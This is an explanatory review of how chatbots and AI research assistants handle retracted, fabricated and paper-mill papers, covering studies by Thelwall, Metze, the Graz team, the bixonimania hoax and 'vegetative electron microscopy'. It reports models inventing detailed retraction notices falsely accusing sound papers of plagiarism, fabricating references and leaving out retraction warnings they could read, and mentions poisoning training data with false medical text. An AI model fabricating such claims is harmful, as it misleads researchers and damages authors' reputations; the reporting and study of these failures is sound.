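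The wording of the prompt may have lowered the scores, because a model could take the instruction to answer "from its title and abstract" to mean that it should ignore everything else. When the models answered "no", they often explained that nothing in the text indicated a retraction. Thelwall acknowledges that other prompts might have produced different results, so 12–18% may not be the most these models could recall.

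### Sound papers that models call retracted

A model can also make the opposite mistake of reporting a retraction that never happened. To measure this, Thelwall asked the three models the same question about 34,070 papers from eight journals published by MDPI. Given the full text, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 55 times and correctly said it was not retracted 48,977 times, an error rate of 0.11%. GPT OSS made 40 of these errors and Gemma 3 made 15. Given only the title and abstract, the models made 28 errors and gave 48,803 correct answers. The full-text error rate is uncertain because nearly half the responses were missing or in the wrong format, most likely because the long input made the models fail to follow the instructions.

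The MDPI set accidentally included three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. When given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. DeepSeek R1 once replied that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction.

When a model wrongly called a paper retracted, it often wrote a detailed retraction notice. For a sound paper in the journal *Fractal and Fractional*, one model produced a notice from a different journal, with a partial DOI, a list of earlier papers that the authors had supposedly copied, and a reference to COPE's guidelines. The notice alleged plagiarism and mathematical errors, and everything in it except the paper's title was false. Thelwall had asked for a copy of the notice in the prompt, and a model without internet access has no notice to copy, so it can only leave the space blank or make something up.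 Thelwall thinks such errors are unlikely to result from a model finding real faults in the paper.

Retractions are rare, so even if a model wrongly calls only about 0.1% of sound papers retracted, most of its claims of retraction can be wrong. Suppose that one paper in a thousand has been retracted, and that someone asks a model about 100,000 papers by title and abstract. A model that recognises 18% of retracted papers would identify 18 of the 100. At the error rate in Thelwall's test, it would also call about 57 sound papers retracted, so roughly three out of four of its claims of retraction would be wrong. The real proportion would probably be higher, because most retracted papers are much less famous than those in the test. A model's claim that a paper has been retracted is therefore little more than a reason to look the paper up in the Retraction Watch Database.

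Chatbots are far more likely to wrongly call a paper retracted when its author has a bad reputation. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which ones had been retracted. The list had 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than anyone else, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 by other researchers called J. Boldt. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They wrongly called almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by the other researchers.

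That difference supports the idea that some apparent memories of retractions are really memories of a reputation. The chatbots seem to have learned that Boldt's work is suspect without learning which papers had been retracted. Some of the models that recognised famous retractions in Thelwall's test may likewise have learned only that a topic was suspect. This has some use as a rough warning, since a Boldt paper deserves an extra check, but it is unfair to co-authors whose work is sound.

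The problem remained when Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later. Some now gave vaguer answers, such as that a paper was "worth double-checking", but Metze considers such answers useless in practice.

### Newer models

The three models Thelwall tested came out in 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Larger models generally remember more rare facts, so the newest ones may well recognise more retractions. Most tests of newer or more powerful chatbots don't show whether they do, because the chatbots could have searched the web.

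In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3 the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one, without asking about retraction. Retraction was mentioned in 49.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 34.4% of Grok's and none of DeepSeek's. None of the three models labelled any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

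ChatGPT's result is far better than GPT-4o mini's zero, but that may not mean that a larger model remembers much more, because ChatGPT supplied links with some of its answers about the sound papers and so may have been searching. DeepSeek seems more likely to have answered from memory alone, since it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. Half is also not a very good result for a chatbot that can look things up. ChatGPT 5, the best of the nine free tools in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, correctly handled 8 of 15 retracted papers.

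### Why models miss retractions

One possible explanation is that retraction notices are rare in the training data. Gracia's 79% supports this for ordinary papers, since a model can't learn about a retraction that its corpus never mentions. The explanation is weaker for the famous papers in Thelwall's tests. Newspapers and websites reported many of those retractions, and Thelwall thinks the information probably appeared several times in the models' training data, whether or not the notice itself did. Thelwall and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the attention a paper had received and the grade GPT-4o mini gave it. If more coverage made a retraction easier to remember, the best-known papers might have had lower grades. But this is only a rough test, because all the papers in the set were well known and popular papers may also be better in other ways.

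Alternatively, the model may contain the information but not connect it firmly to the paper's title and abstract. A news story about a retraction usually names the scientist, the journal and the subject, but seldom quotes the abstract, and the abstract was written before anyone knew of a problem. A model trained on both could learn that a journal withdrew a well-known study of some drug, yet fail to mention this when a user pastes in the abstract. The Boldt results fit this explanation quite well, because the chatbots associated retraction with Boldt's name more reliably than with the individual papers.

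The models may also have had a usable memory that the prompt failed to bring out, as suggested by the many answers that referred only to the supplied text. Thelwall did not test these explanations, and more than one could be true.

It wouldn't be hard to test whether retraction notices are too rare or whether the model fails to connect them to the papers. Someone could ask a model about the same retraction once with the abstract and once with the kind of description a newspaper would use. If the model recognises the retraction only from the description, the missing connection is the problem. To test whether rarity matters, a researcher could count the documents that mention each retraction in a model's public training data and see whether the model recognises the frequently mentioned ones more often. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate, because *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language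 Models?* (2026) gives an example in which its 7-billion-parameter version still answers confidently from outdated science. If notices are too rare, adding more of them to the corpus should help, but if the connection is missing, the developer would do better to put the retraction in the same document as the paper.

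## How chatbots and research assistants with search handle retracted papers

A chatbot with web search can look up whether a paper has been retracted instead of relying on its training. Thelwall tested three offline models, which missed more than 80% of well-known retractions, and concludes that models can barely tell valid studies from retracted ones unless they check online. But a chatbot or research assistant with search may not check, or may not report what it finds. In tests from 2025, these products often presented retracted papers without a warning, including one that the publisher and PubMed had both clearly marked as retracted.

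### From the question to the cited answer

A chatbot or research assistant with search turns a question into a query and runs it against an index, a stored collection of records about papers. It ranks the results and gives text from the top few to a language model, which writes the answer and cites the papers. The information that a paper was retracted can be lost at any of these steps.

Queries are usually about a topic, so the search looks for papers on it and not for retraction notices. The library of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, tested this with a breast-cancer paper that the journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. According to the library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, SciSpace found the paper but not the notice, although the same journal had published both.

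An index depends on the databases it copies from. Elicit searches more than 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex, and most of its features are updated weekly. Those updates help with retractions only if they also refresh the records of old papers. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (March 2024) reported that OpenAlex had mislabelled papers by reducing Crossref's accurate data to a single yes-or-no field called "is_retracted". Any product that relied on that field would have repeated the errors. OpenAlex seems to have improved since then, because it flagged nearly all the papers in Gracia's 2026 sample.

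Search ranking can hide a retracted paper or push it to the top. The librarian Aaron Tay tested this in June 2025 and had great difficulty getting the research assistants SciSpace and scite to bring up a little-known retracted paper (*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*). Tay guesses that some products rank flagged papers lower, but that a famous paper's many citations can outweigh the penalty.

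The product then determines what text the model receives. Many research assistants search only titles and abstracts, according to Library Learning Space, and an abstract written before the retraction contains no warning. If the index stores the retraction in a separate field, the model may never receive it. Tay found that scite and Primo Research Assistant, a tool for library catalogues, summarised papers without a warning even though the tools' records marked the papers as retracted. Undermind, another research assistant, did mention a retraction when its record had "RETRACTED" in the paper's title. This supports NISO's advice to put the word there, since the title normally goes to the model along with the abstract.

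A product that reads the full paper can still have an old copy. In the cancer centre's test, SciSpace had a PDF from before the retraction. When the librarians asked its chat function whether the journal had retracted the paper, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

A model may leave out a retraction warning even when the text contains one. Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped in bold across the page to ChatGPT (using OpenAI's o3 model), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM. None warned of the retraction when asked for a summary. Tay adds that a model often misses such a stamp unless the user asks whether the paper is retracted, so in at least some cases the model could read the stamp but left it out of the summary. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes a similar weakness, in which a model tends to accept irrelevant documents as support simply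 because the search returned them.

Research assistants have largely stopped inventing references, according to Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, so a user who checks whether a cited paper exists will usually find that it does, even if it has been retracted. Following the link can reveal the retraction. Consensus gave no warning about the breast-cancer paper in its answer, but it linked to the publisher's page, which had a red retraction banner. Elicit's summary had no warning either, although its full-text view repeated the word "RETRACTED" throughout.

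### Five questions about fifteen papers

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Sebastian Labenbacher and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz, appeared in May 2026 and tested several ways of asking about the same papers. Between June and September 2025 the team used the free versions of nine tools and asked each of them for:

1. an overview of publications on the paper's keywords
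2. relevant articles on the same keywords
3. a summary of the paper, given its title and authors
4. whether the paper was retracted
5. why it was retracted

The 15 papers were the ten most cited on Retraction Watch's list of retracted papers and the five most recent retractions as of 23 May 2025. The team asked every question twice. Two researchers rated the answers and counted vague wording such as "controversial" as wrong if the answer did not say that the paper had been retracted.

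| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers mentioned without warning in an overview (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repeat (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

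The middle column covers the first two questions. Labenbacher and colleagues write in their abstract that error rates on these questions exceeded 40% in several tools, but in their table only SciSpace exceeds 40%, and four others are at exactly 40%.

The three research assistants, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five answers right for any paper, which is a poor result for products sold to scientists. They were also worse than the six general chatbots at giving an overview, but by a smaller margin. Together they mentioned a retracted paper without a warning in 20 of 45 cases (44%), against 23 of 90 (26%) for the chatbots, and Claude and Perplexity did no better than Consensus and ScienceOS. Much of the difference in the first column probably comes from the last two questions, because a tool that answers only from the text of papers, as SciSpace's chat did in the cancer centre's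 test, can't report a retraction that the text doesn't mention.

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research assistants use databases that their makers don't update regularly, though they acknowledge their test can't show the cause. They separately examined OpenEvidence, a medical tool for health professionals, which did well on overviews but poorly when asked about retractions.

The scores for overviews are hard to interpret because a tool got credit for leaving out a retracted paper even if it had failed to find it. The team later used sound papers to try to measure how well the tools find papers. The tools found the right one in up to 90% of cases, but the companies had updated them by then.

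The team asked about sound papers only in the first two questions, so the study doesn't show how often the tools would wrongly call a paper retracted. The fifth question assumes a retraction, so a chatbot that accepted that assumption for any paper would have scored well on it. The team also asked all five questions about a paper in the same chat, so an earlier answer could have influenced a later one.

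One of the papers, the 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, is a less clear case for a retraction warning. The trial had faults in how some participants were assigned to diets, and in 2018 the journal retracted the paper and published a corrected analysis with similar results. An overview should cite the new version, but someone who relied on the old one would not have been badly misled about the diet.

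### Questions about a topic

People who ask about a topic usually don't know which papers the answer will draw on, so they have no particular reason to check for retractions. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review journalists tested this situation by asking four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025). None of the tools mentioned a retraction, though Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to 5.

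The papers came from an earlier study of ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, by Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and colleagues. According to MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. But Labenbacher and colleagues say the same study found that ChatGPT used retracted papers without acknowledging the retraction in more than 70% of prompts. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so Gu's result is a poor baseline for the other tools.

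Consensus referred to 86% of the retracted papers in the journalists' test but 40% in the Graz test. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. A question built from a paper's findings leads the search to that paper, while a list of keywords can bring up hundreds of others. The tests also used different sets of papers, and neither percentage is a general error rate for Consensus.

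The companies responded to the journalists in different ways:

- Christian Salem, a co-founder of Consensus, admitted that the company hadn't had "great retraction data" until recently. It had begun combining data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch.
- Elicit said that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted and was still working on adding other sources.
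- Ai2 said that its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers.
- Perplexity said that it does not claim to be 100% accurate.
- OpenAI did not comment on the results for ChatGPT.

When the journalists repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only 5 of the 21 papers, down from 18. The improvement is probably real. About a quarter of Consensus's ratings changed on repeat in the Graz test, but if a quarter of the journalists' results had flipped at random, the number would have fallen only to about 14. The improvement suggests that much of the problem was missing data, which a company can fix without building a better language model. A new set of papers would have been a stronger test of how well the fix works in general.

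The improvement also makes the Graz results for Consensus out of date. Labenbacher and colleagues list the version they used as July 2025, which was probably before the company finished the change.

Some products leave out retracted papers. Clarivate's *Retraction awareness* states that its Web of Science Research Assistant excludes them from its answers. This can only work for papers that Web of Science has marked as retracted, and Sebo and Sebo found that Web of Science had 83.6% of the retracted medical papers they looked for. In Tay's tests, Scopus AI also seemed to filter out a retracted paper.

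Tay's tests used just two papers, too few to calculate rates, but they show how much the answer can depend on the publicity around a retraction. One was a widely criticised 2020 paper in *Nature Communications* about mentorship in science. The other, also from 2020, was retracted in June 2021 after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. That retraction had attracted one Retraction Watch post and one comment on PubPeer, a site where researchers discuss published papers.

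| Tool | Well-known retraction | Little-known retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Undermind | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
| Primo Research Assistant | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Elicit | Mentioned | Paper not found |
| scite and SciSpace | Not mentioned | Paper did not come up in ordinary searches |

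Deep research modes, which spend several minutes searching the open web before they write a report, found the Retraction Watch post about the little-known paper. Tay thinks Ai2 ScholarQA recognised the famous retraction because later papers had discussed it. No later paper had discussed the little-known paper, and the tool summarised it as if it were sound. Most retractions get little attention, so results for famous papers probably overstate how well such tools handle retractions.

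### Questions about one study

Each question in the stem-cell test by Yao and colleagues pointed to one retracted paper. One question, for example, asked which study had concluded that particles from bone-marrow stem cells might help to treat glioblastoma, a brain cancer. A model that names the retracted paper has found the right answer, and it fails only if it leaves out the retraction.

The most useful figure is therefore how often a model gave a warning when it used a retracted paper. ChatGPT used one in 74 of its 93 answers and mentioned the retraction in 46 of those 74 (62%). It also explained why the paper had been retracted and advised caution. DeepSeek invented a reference in nearly all its answers, so it used a retracted paper only once, and it gave no warning.

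Yao and colleagues state in one place that Grok used retracted papers in 53 answers, but their table gives 69. Grok mentioned the retraction in 32 answers, which is 60% of 53 or 46% of 69. The table's number must be correct, because Yao and colleagues also report that Grok and ChatGPT used 59 of the same papers, which is more than 53. The number of retractions ChatGPT recognised also differs, from 47 in the text to 46 in the table.

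*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper about AI systems that carry out research, cites this test as showing that the three models used 84 of the 93 papers. But 84 is the number of papers that at least one model used (74 + 69 − 59), so it overstates how often any single model relied on retracted work.

Yao and colleagues found their papers by searching PubMed for titles that contained "retracted" or "retraction", and they note that almost all had a marker on the first page. A model that opened the page therefore had a good chance of detecting the retraction. Detection rates would probably have been lower for papers without a clear marker. Yao and colleagues don't report whether the models had web search switched on, so some of the failures may have come from models answering from memory.

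Grok's answers became more detailed as each session went on, including about retractions, and the pattern started again after a break. A user who asks a single question might therefore get fewer warnings than this test suggests.

### Asking whether a paper has been retracted

In his first study, Thelwall asked GPT-4o mini about the quality of papers without mentioning retraction. He explained to The Scientist, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that asking directly about retraction is "not what a user would do". That is true of someone reading about a new topic, but a researcher finishing a manuscript might well paste in the reference list and ask a chatbot to find any retracted papers. Konradin Metze's team tested this use by giving 21 chatbots its list of papers by Joachim Boldt and others of the same name, as Retraction Watch reported in November 2025.

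The false alarms were nearly as serious as the missed retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than 25 of the 50 retracted papers and wrongly flagged about 10 sound ones as retracted, so roughly three in ten of the papers they flagged were sound. A researcher who deleted every flagged paper from a reference list would lose good sources and still keep most of the retracted ones.

The list was unusually hard because most of the papers had the same author and often similar subjects. Most reference lists contain few or no retracted papers, so chatbots would correctly detect fewer of them. They might also raise fewer false alarms, since few authors have Boldt's reputation. Metze's team asked about all 132 papers in one prompt, and a chatbot would have needed many searches to check each paper properly. Asking about one paper at a time might work better. Serge Horbach, who studies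 science at Radboud University, read the study as a warning not to use chatbots in this way.

A tool that handles one of these tasks well may fail at another. In the Graz test, Copilot mentioned the fewest retracted papers without warning in its overviews, but the other five general chatbots each answered every question correctly for more papers than Copilot did. A product that removes every retracted paper from its index would be excellent at overviews, but it might be unable to tell a user whether a particular paper has been retracted. For someone who doesn't suspect a problem, an unprompted warning matters most. Someone who already has doubts can check the paper in the Retraction Watch Database, which is more reliable than a chatbot.

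### Newer versions

The Graz team tested ChatGPT 4 and 5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5, and Yao's team tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3. The developers of these models have since released more capable ones, and paid versions may have searched more thoroughly even in 2025. There doesn't seem to be a published systematic test of how the leading chatbots of late 2026 handle retracted papers.

The most recent evidence is an anecdote. In 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy article, and it recommended the retracted TIGIT paper. The journal had issued the retraction notice more than two years before they described the exchange, and their request gave ChatGPT a good reason to check. McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the model or report how many questions they tried. Their example shows that the failure still happens, but the rate could be far lower than in 2025.

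*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that could make later tests easier to compare. The score is 1 minus the fraction of an answer's supporting citations that are to retracted papers and carry no warning. An answer with ten supporting papers, one of them retracted and unmarked, would score 0.9. Because retracted papers are rare, almost any tool would score close to 1 on ordinary questions, so the paper recommends focusing mainly on disputed topics and those with a lot of fraud.

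The formula also gives a perfect score to an answer that cites nothing, and to a tool that misses the retracted paper because its search is poor. A tester could correct for this by also asking about sound papers from the same journals and years and reporting how many the tool finds.

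## Fabricated papers and predatory journals as sources for AI answers

An AI research assistant could check every paper it cites against the Retraction Watch Database and still rely on fabricated work, because most suspected paper-mill papers carry no retraction notice. It is hard to measure how often chatbots repeat claims from fabricated papers, since researchers cannot always tell them from genuine ones. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, avoided this problem by fabricating some papers herself.

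### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly gave people sore, discoloured eyelids from too much screen time. She wanted to show her students how a loose mention of a condition on the web could become "a full-blown disease" in a language model, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She picked the name because no doctor would call an eye condition a mania, which is a psychiatric term, according to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*.

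The team published the first of two blog posts on Medium in mid-March. Two preprints followed on Preprints.org, a free server supported by MDPI, on 26 April and 6 May. A careful reader would have noticed the jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The title of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". At least one of the papers states that "this entire paper is made up", and the supposed participants were "fifty made-up individuals". The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and mention funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

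Chatbots began describing the disease as real within weeks. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Perplexity, an AI search engine, said that one person in 90,000 had it. Perplexity may have made up that number or found it in the team's first blog post, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

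Some of the team's questions named the disease, and others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, so a patient with sore eyes would usually have received several sensible answers first.

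Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, particularly Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. But the dates suggest that the April answers came from web search. The first blog post was about six weeks old at most, and developers normally stop collecting training data months before they release a model. The first preprint appeared only in the last days of April, and the second did not exist yet. Some of the chatbots may therefore have had only blog posts to draw on, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about fake papers than most of the news coverage implies.

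Bixonimania reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Its discussion section calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint. NDTV treats this as a sign that researchers rely on AI-generated references. That may be what happened, but the researchers could also have found the preprint through an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles.

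*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), identifies three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and states that the editors no longer trusted the accuracy or provenance of the work. The authors disagreed with the retraction. Their measurements don't depend on the sentence about bixonimania, but it is reasonable to question the rest of the paper, since they evidently had not read one of their sources.

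Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* reported on the experiment, and has also taken down the first. The *Cureus* paper had stood for 16 months and the second preprint for 23. During that time, a status check would have found nothing wrong with either.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made language models more likely to treat bixonimania as real. This is plausible for models trained later, but she doesn't compare answers from before and after the citation, and the chatbots were already treating the disease as real seven months before the *Cureus* paper appeared. The paper's claim about bixonimania is also in its discussion, not its abstract, so a research assistant that searches only abstracts would have missed it.

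Later answers were inconsistent. When *Nature* asked ChatGPT about bixonimania in March 2026, the answer called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later ChatGPT described the disease as real. OpenAI said its technology had become better at providing accurate medical information, and Google attributed Gemini's original answer to an earlier model. Chatbots began giving corrected answers once the experiment was public, but this is weak evidence that newer models are better at recognising fabricated papers, because a web search for "bixonimania" now turns up news stories and a Wikipedia article about the hoax.

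### What a single invented disease can't show

The experiment showed that openly absurd text could get into medical answers from several large AI companies' models, and past a journal's reviewers. It can't show how often this happens because it used only one invented disease. The team would also have needed a second invented disease, with nothing written about it, as a comparison to find out how much the planted pages mattered, because some models will describe almost anything a user names.

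*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on the names of 200 invented species of microbe. The models had to assign each species to a knowledge group, and the prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. They still treated the species as real in 33.6% of 11,399 answers. The best model, GPT-5 nano, made this mistake 0.5% of the time, and the worst, a small Llama model, 92%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were right in at least 96% of cases.

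A chatbot running on one of the weaker models might therefore discuss bixonimania without having drawn on the planted pages. The content of its answers is better evidence of their source. Gemini mentioned blue light, which nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests, so it probably got that detail from the planted pages, unless the question had already mentioned it. A model that correctly answers "NA" from memory might still accept an invented species if a web search returned a paper about it. The microbe test did not examine this.

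Using an invented word also meant that a search could return only what the team had planted, since nobody had written a sound paper about bixonimania. A fabricated paper about aspirin would be among thousands of real ones, though one about a rarely studied gene might not be.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but has no meaning, and it got into both papers and language models without anyone planting it. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two unrelated errors. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s read across a column break and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, two Iranian papers, published in 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. It was probably a mistranslation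 of "scanning electron microscopy", a very common technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models passages from the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently filled in the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team compared what is public about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

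The models had learned the phrase, but scientists didn't necessarily get it from them. The two Iranian papers predate GPT-3, and the same mistranslation could explain many of the later ones, since most of the articles investigators found included authors from Iran (Retraction Watch, 2025). Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suspects that an AI model picked up the phrase from the old scan and that a network of fraudsters then copied the machine-generated text from paper to paper. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, which fits his theory but would also fit growing use of translation software.

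Google Scholar listed 22 of the affected papers in April 2025, and publishers have treated them very differently. Springer Nature retracted one in 2024, a study on removing ibuprofen from wastewater that matched a Telegram advertisement selling authorship. MDPI corrected the wording of another. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a third, telling Retraction Watch that the editor accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, which are not plants. Elsevier later issued a correction.

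As of February 2025, the ibuprofen paper was the only one that a publisher had retracted. A tool that filtered out retracted papers would have let through all the others, even though each contains a phrase that any reviewer who knew microscopy should have caught. This error is unusual because people can search for it. An invented measurement in ordinary English could spread in the same way without giving anyone a phrase to search for.

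### Why these papers are easy to find

Predatory journals get their money from authors, so they have no reason to charge readers, and crawlers can easily copy their papers. Paper-mill articles in open-access journals, such as Hindawi's, are just as easy to copy. Many sound papers are behind a paywall, where a crawler may get only the abstract. Mill papers are also very numerous, and their number is growing fast.

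Search engines add to the problem when they don't distinguish between journals. Google Scholar, the best-known free search engine for research, collects papers with automated crawlers and decides what to include mainly on technical grounds. Anyone can upload a paper for it to index, and users can't limit a search to peer-reviewed work. For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) searched the site for papers containing either of two phrases that ChatGPT often produced, which whoever wrote the papers had presumably pasted in without noticing. About 62% of the papers they found (139) did not declare any use of AI, and the team classed these as questionable.

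| Where the paper appeared | Questionable papers |
|---|---|
| Journals outside the main quality-controlled indexes | 89 |
| Journals in at least one of those indexes | 19 |
| University databases (student papers) | 19 |
| Preprint servers and similar (working papers) | 12 |

Google Scholar listed all of the papers as regular results. More than half (57%) were about health, the environment or computing, and most existed in several copies. The 20 health papers together appeared at 46 other web addresses, often on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. Each copy gives a web crawler or a chatbot's search another chance to find the text, even after a retraction.

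"GPT-fabricated" is a strong label for these papers. Researchers with weak English may have used ChatGPT to write up a real experiment, and a leftover stock phrase shows that they were careless but not that they invented data. Haider and colleagues read the articles and judged that almost all of them probably contained AI-written text throughout, but they did not analyse which parts were fabricated. Their search also missed any paper whose author had deleted the stock phrases, so the count of 139 is almost useless for estimating the total.

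These figures also don't show how often AI tools cite predatory journals. A journal outside the main indexes may be honest but small, and a paper that Google Scholar lists may never appear in a chatbot's answer. Elicit, for example, relies on other indexes. To count directly, someone would have to collect the sources a tool cites for many ordinary questions and check each journal. The result would depend on which list of predatory journals they used, because the lists conflict.

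A few bad papers in the training data may be enough to make a model give false answers. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that a very small share of false medical text in the training data made a model's answers more harmful. But they were testing deliberate attacks. Paper mills want publications to sell and don't usually care what a model learns, so their false claims are scattered over thousands of minor topics. This should harm any one answer less than the same amount of false text on a single subject.

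### AI output that goes back into the literature

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of the biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Most of that may be harmless editing, but an earlier audit by the same team flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in PubMed Central, including 18 of the 30 references in one paper on urinary-diversion surgery. The fabricated references had plausible titles and authors, but their identifiers led to unrelated papers. According to *Dead Science Walking*, the company GPTZero found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

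*Dead Science Walking* argues that such errors could reinforce themselves through "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments or simulations and write papers with little human help. Suppose several of these systems read the same one-sided literature and reach the same false conclusion. A later system might count their papers as independent confirmation, although none of the papers reported a new experiment. No individual paper would have to be fraudulent, so an auditor who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

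Journals have preferred positive results since before AI, so the literature makes hypotheses look more successful than they are. The paper measures this with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are actually true. For psychology, it puts the first share at 92% and the second at 36%, the proportion of studies that held up in a large replication project, which gives a gap of 0.56. It estimates gaps of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

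An AI system could widen the gap in three places, and the paper assigns a multiplier to each:

- **Retrieval (1.4):** a query about a hypothesis tends to match the abstracts that support it better than those that report no effect.
- **Generation (1.3):** the model turns mixed evidence into a more confident account than the studies justify.
- **Evaluation (1.2):** an automated reviewer prefers fluent, novel and positive claims when it decides which ideas to pursue.

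Multiplying them gives an "amplification index" of 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18. The multipliers are assumptions. *Dead Science Walking* calls them "first-order estimates, not direct measurements of a deployed AI scientist" and describes them as conservative choices based on related research.

Some of that research gives the multipliers little support. The retrieval multiplier rests partly on a study showing that strong results are more likely to be published than null ones, but the null result gap already includes that bias. The evaluation multiplier rests partly on the finding that AI judges favour whichever of two answers comes first, which is unrelated to whether a result is positive. The generation multiplier has better support, from research in which AI summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of cases.

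The paper also reports results with lower multipliers and still finds amplification, of 1.52 with one set and 1.33 with another. This is limited reassurance, because the multipliers are by definition at least 1, so the index can never show a system correcting the bias. A research assistant that deliberately looked for failed replications might well correct it.

The meaning of the index isn't entirely clear either. The paper uses the same symbol for the index multiplied by the gap, which for psychology is 2.18 × 0.56 ≈ 1.22. But the gap is a difference between two shares, so it can't be larger than 1. The paper acknowledges that 1.22 isn't a probability and interprets it as a "saturated" state in which almost nothing pushes the system to report failures. The figure of 2.18 is safer to read as an illustration of how small biases add up than as a claim that AI makes the literature twice as misleading.

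The index covers only one pass through the system. Feedback occurs when the output returns as preprints, citations or training data for the next system. The paper compares this to "model collapse", in which models trained on their own output gradually lose the rare cases in the original data. In science, those rare cases would be failed experiments and cautious conclusions.

Evidence supports separate parts of this loop. Chatbots repeated the planted text about bixonimania, a journal published it, and AI-written papers and invented references are already in the indexes that AI tools search. None of this shows that a later model gave worse answers because of what an earlier model wrote. *Dead Science Walking* does not claim that current systems have produced all the failures it describes.

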